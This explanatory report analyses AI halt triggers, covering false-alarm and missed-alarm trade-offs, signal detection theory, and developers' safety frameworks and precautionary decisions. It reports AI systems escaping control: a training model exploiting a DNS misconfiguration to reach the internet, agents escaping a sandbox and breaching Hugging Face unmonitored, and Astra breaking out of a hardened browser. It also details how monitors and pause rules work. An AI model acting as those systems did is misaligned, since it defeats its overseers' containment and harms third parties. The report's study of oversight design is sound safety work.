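# False alarms, missed alarms and the cry-wolf problem for AI halt triggers

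## What an AI halt trigger is and how it can go wrong

A halt trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a developer to stop training, using or releasing an AI system if specified evidence of danger appears. The stop is called a halt, and the strength of evidence needed to fire the trigger is its threshold. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, have published such rules since 2023. A trigger that is too sensitive stops safe work at great expense, while one that is not sensitive enough fails to prevent a disaster. Repeated false alarms may also produce a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more weakly to an alarm because earlier ones were false.

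OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one such rule. The framework covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three fields of capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a "High" level and a higher "Critical" level for each. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws still unknown to the software's maker) for many well-defended real systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. At that level, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

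At OpenAI, a test score does not trigger a halt by itself. The company first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, then reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper investigation, such as having experts try to draw out the dangerous behaviour. The panel then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects.

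A halt also stops less than the wording suggests. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not meet new security controls. This was a precautionary trigger, which fires when nobody can rule out a danger, before anyone has shown that it exists.

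### The four outcomes

An alarm, or a halt that follows from one, can turn out in four ways.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm or halt | Hit: a monitor catches a model that has reached the internet from a closed training run | False alarm: a monitor stops a security engineer's legitimate work as suspected misuse |
| No alarm or halt | Missed alarm: AI agents break out of a test and attack another company while no monitor is watching | Correct silence: a developer rightly rates a model below Critical and carries on |

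The hit in the table happened in September 2026, when a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. No such warning came in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped.

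OpenAI warned customers in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards may occasionally raise false alarms and slow, pause or stop legitimate activity, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

Correct silence is the hardest of the four to be sure of, because a missed alarm looks the same until something goes wrong. OpenAI rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High rather than Critical, so the clause on halting development was not triggered. Whether that was right depends on whether the tests revealed everything the model could do, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability.

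Two measures of false alarms have confusingly similar names. The false alarm rate is the share of safe situations in which the alarm fires. The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that turn out to be false. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 training runs, 20 dangerous and 980 safe, and the alarm fires on 18 of the dangerous runs and 49 of the safe ones. The false alarm rate is 49 of the 980 safe runs, or 5%. The false alarm ratio is 49 of the 67 alarms, or 73%. The detector's designer could fairly call it good, even though whoever responds to its alarms finds nothing wrong almost three times out of four.

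The two figures differ because of the base rate, which is how often the danger is present before anyone has seen any evidence. Here it is 2%. If only two of the 1,000 runs had been dangerous, the same detector would have produced about 50 false alarms and at most two hits. The false-alarm ratio would then be about 96%, although the false-alarm rate would still be 5%.

OpenAI says in its Framework that it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of alarms that are true (27% in the first example), and recall is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm (90%). When a danger is rare, precision is much harder to achieve than recall. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision, and how far to lower it depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does.

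### Halts that nobody can verify

These counts require that somebody eventually learns which runs were dangerous, but for many AI halts nobody will. An evacuation order does not stop a hurricane, so anyone can see afterwards whether the storm came. A halt in training, however, may remove the danger itself. If it does, no disaster happens, and the evidence looks the same as if the halt had prevented nothing. This is an unverifiable halt, and most observers will think it was needless.

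How well people can check whether an alarm was correct depends on what the trigger measured. Engineers can usually tell from network logs whether a model reached the internet. Claims about capability can also be tested, but this takes longer. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. It ran further evaluations and concluded by 1 September that the model met the threshold. No evaluation can establish whether Astra would have caused severe harm under the old controls.

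OpenAI limits its tracked categories to harms that are "net new", meaning nobody could cause them in the same way without frontier AI, and that are either immediate or impossible to remedy. Such harms have no past record from which to estimate a base rate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, which isn't possible when a harm is irreversible or global in scale.

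A missed alarm leaves a record of the attack that developers can use to test new monitoring, which they can't do with an attack that a halt prevented. After the July break-in, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face.

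The downsides of caution, meanwhile, are easy to see. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It puts the overhead of expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored activity. Someone who counts only visible effects will conclude that halts have large downsides and no benefits, even if every halt was justified.

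### Two ways in which false alarms do harm

Alarm fatigue occurs when staff exposed to very many alarms, most of which need no action, start to respond more slowly or not at all. It could arise at an AI company with monitoring like the system OpenAI described in August. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

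That rule puts the burden of proof on continuing, which is sensible when the danger may develop quickly. Under it, though, each false page takes up to half an hour of skilled attention or interrupts a run, and a team that receives enough of them has good reason to start dismissing flags at a glance.

The other kind of harm can follow from a single event. A company stops a costly training run, nothing bad happens, and the directors, customers or politicians who bore the consequences refuse to support the next halt. They refuse because of a judgement about the policy, not because their attention has dulled, and that judgement may be wrong if nobody could verify whether the halt was needed.

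Even a justified halt can reduce support in this way. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman later acknowledged that the pause had hurt OpenAI competitively.

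Both kinds of harm make people less likely to comply with an alarm or order, but a remedy for one can worsen the other. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a paper on how a government might run the development of very powerful AI, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends setting the threshold for reporting a capability to the project's leadership well below the threshold for a pause. This buffer gives leaders early warning without an expensive halt each time, but it also creates more reports to read, most of which will lead to nothing.

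### How firm the existing triggers are

Company triggers are generally if-then commitments, which require certain safeguards if a model shows a certain capability. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI say a complete commitment would pair a measurable threshold for the risk with a measurable threshold for the safeguards, and would commit the company to pause development or deployment if it cannot meet the safeguard threshold.

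One assessment graded the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, so outsiders have little basis for judging when a condition for halting has been met. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for serious steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

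The grades are based on documents rather than conduct, and on standards from older industries. But the industry's youth does not explain all of the shortfall, since a company that adopted its peers' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Weak wording also has some legal significance. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises only to consider a pause can presumably decide against one without violating its framework.

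By comparison, OpenAI's rule to "halt further development" is blunt, as was its predecessor. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below with safeguards in place. Yet the 2025 version gives OpenAI considerable discretion. Its leadership decides whether to accept the panel's finding, and the company writes the standards it must meet to end the halt. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also relax its own. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer. The critic ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much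 of a commitment".

The clause's first real use gives that criticism some support. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development during August but did not formally designate the model Critical until 1 September, in the same announcement that declared its safeguards sufficient for release. In 2025, the company had written that it expected to update the Framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document when Astra reached that level, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and no successor appears to have come out by the start of December 2026.

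Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has gone further and withdrawn its trigger. Its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023 required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to comply with safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of capability with required safeguards for each, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

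Anthropic dropped that commitment in Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Neither reason concerns an earlier needless halt. It seems that what a developer expects to lose by halting can be enough to make it abandon a trigger, even without a false alarm.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said openly that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have believed Anthropic would pause alone, and that the company was responsible for this impression. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow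 the matter closely regard the commitments as broken, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises. The defence is fair as a reading of the policy's text, but it also concedes a larger weakness, because a trigger that its owner can rewrite before it fires has little behind it except the owner's reputation.

Anthropic has revised the policy again since February, starting與 small clarifications in version 3.1 in April. By 8 July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which has chapters on risk reports and governance and an appendix on commitments related to competitors, but no chapter on pausing.

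Some narrower triggers have meanwhile become firmer. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the network, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A separate control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. No panel has to agree beforehand that the danger is Critical, and engineers can soon find out whether the alarm was correct. For the broader capability thresholds, Altman and Brockman proposed in late November that all developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. People Matters reports that they argued common standards would keep companies that put safety first from falling behind those that do not.

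## Where to set the threshold

A developer that commits to a halt trigger must still decide how strong the evidence has to be to fire it. The standard tool for such decisions is signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s to detect faint electronic signals in noise. A 1966 textbook by Green and Swets, *Signal detection theory and psychophysics*, applied it to the human senses, and researchers have since used it to study radiologists and airport baggage screeners.

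The theory distinguishes between how well a test can tell dangerous systems from safe ones and how much evidence to demand before acting on the result. A developer can change the evidence requirement by editing a document, but it needs to build a better test to tell the systems apart more reliably.

### Evidence that overlaps

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) starts with a doctor who measures eye pressure to detect glaucoma. In the paper's illustration, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The doctor has to set a threshold somewhere in that range. Lowering it catches more glaucoma but also gives more false alarms.

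Placing the threshold well does not remove the overlap. CREATE (2022), a security research centre at the University of Southern California, says that the scores of dangerous and harmless airline passengers will overlap, however accurate the algorithm that picks them out for extra screening. AI developers face the same problem with scores from a test of hacking ability, or with a monitor's ratings of how suspicious a model's behaviour looks.

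The usual measure of how far apart the two groups lie is d′ ("d prime"). Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard version, in which the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Here d′ is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the width of the curves. A test with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the groups apart. At a d′ of 2, a threshold halfway between the averages catches 84% of dangerous cases and flags 16% of safe ones.

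With d′ still at 2, a developer who sets the threshold to flag only 5% of safe cases catches 64% of the dangerous ones, while one who accepts flagging 50% catches 98%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the share of safe cases flagged, for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the developer along this curve. Catching more dangerous cases without flagging more safe ones requires a better test, which raises the whole curve.

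The area under the curve measures accuracy independently of the threshold. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test, and equals the chance that the test picks out the dangerous case from a random pair of one dangerous and one safe case. For a d′ of 2, the area is about 0.92. This figure assumes the bell curves have equal widths, and Swets (1986) warns in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* that real data do not support that assumption. Calculations with d′ are therefore better for showing how moving a threshold changes the error rates than for predicting their exact values.

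If nobody fixes a threshold, each person who reads the evidence will apply their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took the same 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had 121 technicians inspect them for cracks with ultrasound. Swets and colleagues found that the technicians' false alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. An internal panel that decides case by case whether a model is too dangerous could be just as inconsistent, and nobody would notice because there would be so few cases to compare.

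### Weighing a needless halt against a catastrophe

Weather forecasters use the cost-loss rule to turn a probability into a decision. If protective action costs C and avoids a loss of L, it is worth taking whenever the probability of harm exceeds C divided by L. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Responding to a shout costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10, or $60 in total, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each does $600 of damage. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even though up to 90% of his shouts could then be false.

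Now suppose that any halt costs a developer 1 unit, a catastrophe costs it 100, and 2% of its training runs are dangerous. Suppose too that a dangerous run always ends in catastrophe unless the developer halts it, and that halting always works. Under the cost-loss rule, the developer should halt any run with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. The average run, at 2%, is already above that threshold. Halting every run would cost 1 unit per run, and halting none would cost an average of 2, so the developer needs a test mainly to find out which runs are safe enough to continue.

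Suppose the developer has a test that catches 90% of dangerous runs and flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 200 of them dangerous, the test flags 180 dangerous runs and 980 safe ones, so about 84% of its alarms are false. But a flagged run still has a 16% chance of being dangerous, far above the 1% line, while an unflagged run has a chance of about 0.2%. The developer should therefore act on every alarm.

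Swets and colleagues cite a far more extreme estimate for a detector of plastic explosives in luggage. The detector caught 95% of bombs and flagged 5% of harmless bags, but bombs are so rare that it would have raised about five million false alarms for each real one.

Most tests give a score, so the developer also has to choose where on the scale to draw the line. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out the best place in 1954. Their formula, as Swets and colleagues present it, uses the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a given score is from a dangerous run than from a safe one. With p standing for the base rate, the developer should halt when the likelihood ratio exceeds:

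((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / net benefit of a hit)

In the example, the base rate contributes 0.98/0.02, or 49. A false alarm loses 1. A hit also loses 1 but avoids a loss of 100, for a net benefit of 99. The best cutoff is therefore 49/99, or about 0.5. The developer should halt on any score that a safe run is no more than about twice as likely to produce as a dangerous run, which includes some scores more typical of safe runs.

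Landy converts that cutoff into a score threshold by dividing the cutoff's natural logarithm by d′ and adding half of d′. With a d′ of 2, the threshold is 0.65 standard deviations above the average score of safe runs. A trigger set there halts about 26% of safe runs and about 91% of dangerous ones, and about 93% of its halts are needless. The average cost is 0.45 per run, less than half the cost of halting everything. A run that scores exactly at the threshold has a 1% chance of being dangerous, so the formula agrees with the cost-loss rule.

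A trigger whose alarms are false 93% of the time will look broken to most people, even if its threshold is set correctly. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum post, the boy warns only of a 5% chance of a wolf, and the villagers call him an alarmist when they find none. According to Swets and colleagues, aviation officials have asked whether one true cockpit alarm in 20 is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. The trigger in the example does only slightly better, with about one true alarm in 15.

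Swets and colleagues argue that any threshold implies some balance of costs and benefits, whether or not anyone states it. This includes thresholds left to expert judgement, which people may prefer if they dislike putting a number on how bad a catastrophe would be. For example, a company that refuses to halt until danger is more likely than not is acting as though a catastrophe were at most twice as bad as a halt. Stating the figures at least allows other people to dispute them.

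It is easier to put figures on the two errors when both do the same kind of harm. An example from the National Academies on cancer screening counts everything in years of life, with 0.5 years gained from early detection and 0.05 lost to a false positive. For AI halts, a false alarm mostly wastes money and time, while a missed alarm may lead to deaths, and the people harmed by a halt may not be the ones it protects.

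### When needless halts weaken later ones

The calculation so far assumes that people carry out every halt order. If each false halt instead reduces compliance by 20 percentage points for the next ten runs, the loss from a false halt is 1 unit plus whatever losses the trigger fails to prevent in those runs because of the lower compliance.

That extra loss depends on how much the trigger normally saves, which depends on its threshold, so the loss and the threshold have to be calculated together. They are consistent at a threshold where the trigger, with full compliance, saves about 1.4 units per run compared with never halting. Losing a fifth of that saving for ten runs adds 2.8 units, so the total loss from a false halt is 3.8. Using 3.8 instead of 1 in the formula raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 1.9. The trigger then halts about 9% of safe runs and flags about 75% of dangerous ones,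 and 86% of its halts are needless.

A higher threshold makes the test miss more dangerous runs, but the developer stops more dangerous runs overall because compliance with halt orders is higher. If every false order lowers compliance, whether or not anyone obeys it, compliance under the original threshold averages about 50%. The developer therefore flags 91% of dangerous runs but stops only about 45%. Under the higher threshold, compliance averages about 82%, and the developer stops about 61%.

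How far to raise the threshold depends on how long the damage lasts:

| Runs for which compliance stays reduced | Probability of danger that justifies a halt | Safe runs halted | Dangerous runs flagged | Halts that are needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 26% | 91% | 93% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 14% | 82% | 89% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 9% | 75% | 86% |
| 20 | 5.8% | 6% | 67% | 81% |
| 50 | 10.5% | 3% | 55% | 73% |

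The table counts the loss from each false halt separately, assuming full compliance otherwise. Successive losses overlap, and accounting for this lowers the flagged share of dangerous runs by one to four percentage points. At ten runs, for instance, the best trigger would halt about 8% of safe runs and flag 73% of dangerous ones. If disobeyed orders do no damage, the figures become 10% and 77%.

The calculation also assumes that a justified halt has no effect on compliance. But if nobody can verify that a halt was justified, people may mistake it for a false alarm. Applying the same 2.8-unit penalty to justified halts moves the cutoff only from about 1.88 to 1.94, because they make up only about 14% of all halts.

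The 20-point penalty is invented, and it may be too harsh for a single mistake. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, says that people's response usually does not fall after one false alarm if they understand why it happened. She says repeated false alarms are different, and that warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective over time at getting people to act. If a good explanation can shorten the damage from 20 runs to five, the table shows that the developer can set the threshold to flag 82% of dangerous runs instead of 67%. Publishing the reasons for a halt may therefore improve safety as much as a modestly better test would.

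### Roulston and Smith's model

Roulston and Smith published a model of this trade-off for weather warnings. They kept the cost-loss rule but made compliance depend on the threshold, because a forecaster who warns at lower probabilities will be wrong more often. In their simplest version, a forecaster who warns at a probability of 60% gets 60% compliance, and one who warns at 10% gets 10%. They also assume that all forecast probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common. Their "false alarm rate" is what this report calls the false alarm ratio.

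Under those assumptions, the best threshold can be calculated exactly. When protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, it is about 58%, whereas the ordinary cost-loss rule would put it near zero. Roulston and Smith point out that 58% is close to the 60% at which Britain's Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather, and they suggest that imperfect compliance might justify so high a threshold.

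The 58% figure is not a reliable guide for AI. Roulston and Smith chose the link between threshold and compliance because it was the simplest available, and they say the real relationship is poorly understood. Forecasts of rare events also cluster near zero, so Roulston and Smith built a second version of their model in which high probabilities are uncommon and users' tolerance of false alarms can vary. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, raising the threshold could reduce average costs by more than half, but only if confident forecasts were fairly common and users were only mildly intolerant of false alarms. In that case the best threshold was about 30%. When confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant, the saving fell below 5%.

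That last result is discouraging for AI, where a confident forecast of catastrophe would presumably be rare. The worked example is more encouraging, because raising the threshold there reduces the average cost from about 1.23 to 0.86 per run. The two calculations assume that people react to different things. In the worked example, people react to the number of recent false halts, so they still trust a trigger that seldom fires, even if most of its halts are needless. Roulston and Smith's users react to the proportion of warnings that prove false, which stays high at any useful threshold when danger is rare.

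This difference greatly changes the best threshold. If compliance in the worked example followed Roulston and Smith's simplest rule, the best threshold would be roughly a 37% probability of danger. The trigger would flag only a quarter of dangerous runs, and people would obey it a little more than a third of the time, so it would stop about one dangerous run in eleven. Before choosing a threshold, a developer would therefore want to know whether its directors and customers keep count of needless halts or judge the trigger by its success rate.

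Roulston and Smith advise giving people the probability and letting them decide. The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reports that in earlier studies, people who received numerical risks made better decisions than those who received only a single best guess, though they still fell short of the best possible decisions. A halt trigger cannot leave the decision open in the same way, but a developer can publish the probability along with the order. A halt announced at a 4% chance of danger is not a mistake just because the danger doesn't appear.

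### Unknown odds

Every calculation above starts from a base rate and an ROC curve. Nobody knows either for an unprecedented catastrophe, and the best threshold is sensitive to both. With a d′ of 2 and no loss of credibility, it would be best to halt about 4% of safe runs if one run in 500 were dangerous, and 58% if one in ten were. The problem exists even for well-understood conditions such as HIV. Swets and colleagues calculate that the best likelihood-ratio cutoff for HIV ranges from 3,000 down to about 1, because the base rate varies so much between the groups that doctors test.

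A developer can check whether the decision changes across a range of base rates. For the test that catches 90% of dangerous runs and flags 10% of safe ones, halting after an alarm is right if the base rate is above about 0.11%, or one run in 900, and continuing after a clean result is right if it is below about 8%. People whose estimates fall between those two rates can therefore agree to follow the test, even if their estimates differ by a factor of 70.

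Uncertainty about the test itself is a bigger problem. A developer can estimate how often a test flags safe systems by running it on systems that everyone accepts are safe, but estimating how often it catches dangerous ones requires dangerous examples. Suppose the test actually catches only 50% of dangerous systems. The developer should still halt after an alarm, but a run with a clean result now has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, just above the level that justifies a halt, so the developer should halt that one too. It is therefore much easier to overrate a clean result than an alarm, which remains worth acting on even when a test is much worse than its designers believe.

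The records that might settle these questions are also hard to collect. Swets and colleagues say that the method under evaluation must not help decide which cases count as positive, because it would then be judged partly against its own output. Evaluations of halt triggers are vulnerable to this error. If a developer treats every halted run as dangerous because the trigger fired, the trigger will appear to have no false alarms.

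### Enormous losses and danger that returns

If the assumed loss is large enough, following the cost-loss rule means halting on almost any evidence. In the example, if the loss assigned to a catastrophe rises from 100 to 10,000, the best threshold halts 95% of safe runs. Someone who assigns human extinction a near-infinite loss would halt whatever the test showed. Critics can fairly say that the arithmetic then adds nothing to the assumption about the loss.

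Loss of credibility weakens this conclusion considerably. If each false halt reduces compliance by 20 points for ten runs, the best threshold when a missed catastrophe has a loss of 10,000 halts about 11% of safe runs and flags about 78% of dangerous ones, close to the 9% and 75% for a loss of 100. A larger catastrophe makes it more important both to halt now and to have people obey the next order, and the two effects nearly cancel out. This argument works only if there will be a next order. If the first missed catastrophe could prevent any later runs, preserving credibility is worth less, and the case for a low threshold becomes somewhat stronger again.

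A halt may also delay the danger without removing it. The developer may later resume the run with the same weaknesses, or a competitor may build a similar system meanwhile. The cost-loss rule can account for this, because L is the loss that halting avoids, not the whole loss. If a halt prevents only a fifth of the expected damage, L falls from 100 to 20, and the developer should halt only when the chance of danger exceeds 5%. Assuming false alarms don't reduce the trigger's credibility, the best trigger then halts about 7% of safe runs and catches 70% of dangerous ones.

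How much loss a halt avoids depends largely on what the developer does during it. A month of repairing security could make the system safe to resume, but merely waiting may achieve nothing. It would therefore make sense for a trigger to specify both the evidence that starts a halt and the work the developer will do during it.

### Better tests and second tests

Much of the argument over thresholds is about how to divide a mediocre test's errors between false alarms and missed alarms. A better test reduces both. If compliance falls for ten runs after each false halt, raising d′ from 2 to 3 in the worked example lets the best trigger flag 89% of dangerous runs while halting 4% of safe ones. No threshold achieves both rates when d′ is 2.

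Improvements of this kind can come from combining evidence more carefully. Swets and colleagues describe a study in which general radiologists read mammograms using a checklist of features and a statistical estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the share of cancers they caught rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept catching 67% and reduced false alarms from 20% to 8%. Developing such an aid requires a set of cases with known outcomes. No such set exists for AI catastrophes, but developers can build one for narrower dangers, such as escapes from a test environment.

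Gathering more evidence before halting can also help. Suppose a developer gives every flagged run a second test, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, and halts only the runs that both tests flag. The developer then stops 1% of safe runs and 81% of dangerous ones, and the false alarm ratio falls from 84% to 38%.

Whether the second test is worth running depends on how much harm a false halt does. A run that fails the first test and passes the second still has a 2% chance of being dangerous. If a false halt does only 1 unit of harm, that 2% is above the 1% threshold, so the developer should halt whatever the second test shows. Once the loss of credibility raises the threshold to about 4%, the developer is justified in continuing a run that passes the second test.

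It is optimistic to assume that errors are independent, because two tests of the same AI model may share a blind spot, such as an ability that neither draws out. Even in medicine, a positive result can remain probably false after a second test confirms it. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for HIV testing among a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom were infected. An employee who tested positive on both the best screening test and the best confirmatory test had only a 13% probability of being infected.

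A second test also takes time, which a fast-moving danger may not allow. Swets and colleagues mention the possibility of setting two or three thresholds at once, each tied to a stronger action than the last. A developer could use a low threshold to restrict a model's access to networks and tools while further tests run, and a higher one to stop the training run. The restriction would have to cause little enough disruption for staff to tolerate it often.

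## How accurate the warning signs for AI danger are

The worked examples above used invented error rates. No AI developer appears to have published real ones for the evidence that would set off a halt trigger. The closest substitutes are four precautionary decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI, a laboratory trial relevant to two of them, and the incidents of 2026, some of which came to light months late.

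### Four precautionary alarms

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy required them for any model that had reached the relevant capability threshold or that Anthropic could not yet confirm was far enough below it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but for Opus 4 it could rule out only the need for safeguards above ASL-3. Anthropic cited no test score in the announcement, pointing instead to the pace of progress and the benefit of practising the safeguards early. It said it might remove them if the model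 proved to be below the threshold.

OpenAI published more evidence two months later, when it classed ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High in biology. A High model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several tests, some of which could not have distinguished a High model from a lower one. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, every model beat the average human score of 40%, including the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not classed as High. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%.

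Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests, and rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students and others who already had laboratory experience. They thought novices would still need practical skills and that the agent's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. OpenAI concluded that it had no "definitive evidence" of High capability, but that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" and that small gains add up. It used the same wording when it classed GPT-5 as High.

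Fortune (2025) wrote that the label meant the model could give novices meaningful help. Anyone who mistakes a precaution for a finding in this way will probably count it as a false alarm if no attack follows.

In February 2026, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first to receive a High rating for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary thresholds", one each for competition-style hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and multi-step operations on an imitation network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI calls passing them "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, so it expects the trigger to catch some models that are not really High. The tests are also easier than real attacks in some ways. For example, the imitation network has no defenders who might notice and interrupt an intruder.

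OpenAI had kept the predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because its performance was not consistent enough. On the web-application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The puzzles also showed no material change. Any clear difference between the two models must have come from the simulated network or from other evidence that OpenAI's reviewers considered. Sam Altman did not mention this uncertainty when he announced the new model, which Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling the first that "hits 'high'".

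The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is much stronger. OpenAI issued its first warning on 7 August 2026, based on only a few days of preliminary results and some expert assessments. By 1 September, Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 severe flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

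Even so, OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened real-world systems, and the company described successes against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI, which had raised the alarm, still had to judge whether that evidence met the definition. Its judgement has some outside support. Forkast reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra able to carry out attacks on software supply chains in simulated environments.

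Astra is the only one of the four cases in which the developer soon replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite finding. One confirmed alarm is far too few to estimate a false alarm ratio. The other three also led to extra safeguards rather than halts, and a company can reasonably add safeguards on weaker evidence than it would need to stop a training run. Even a complete record of how those alarms turned out would therefore be of little use in judging a trigger that stops work.

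### A laboratory check on the biology alarms

The best evidence that the biology alarms might have been false comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks working in a real laboratory. One group of 77 had internet access and the leading AI models, with safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 people had only the internet. The models included the Claude Opus 4 series, which had prompted Anthropic's alarm, and OpenAI's o3, from the same family as ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks.

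The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, as a model of how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further on average. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had succeeded.

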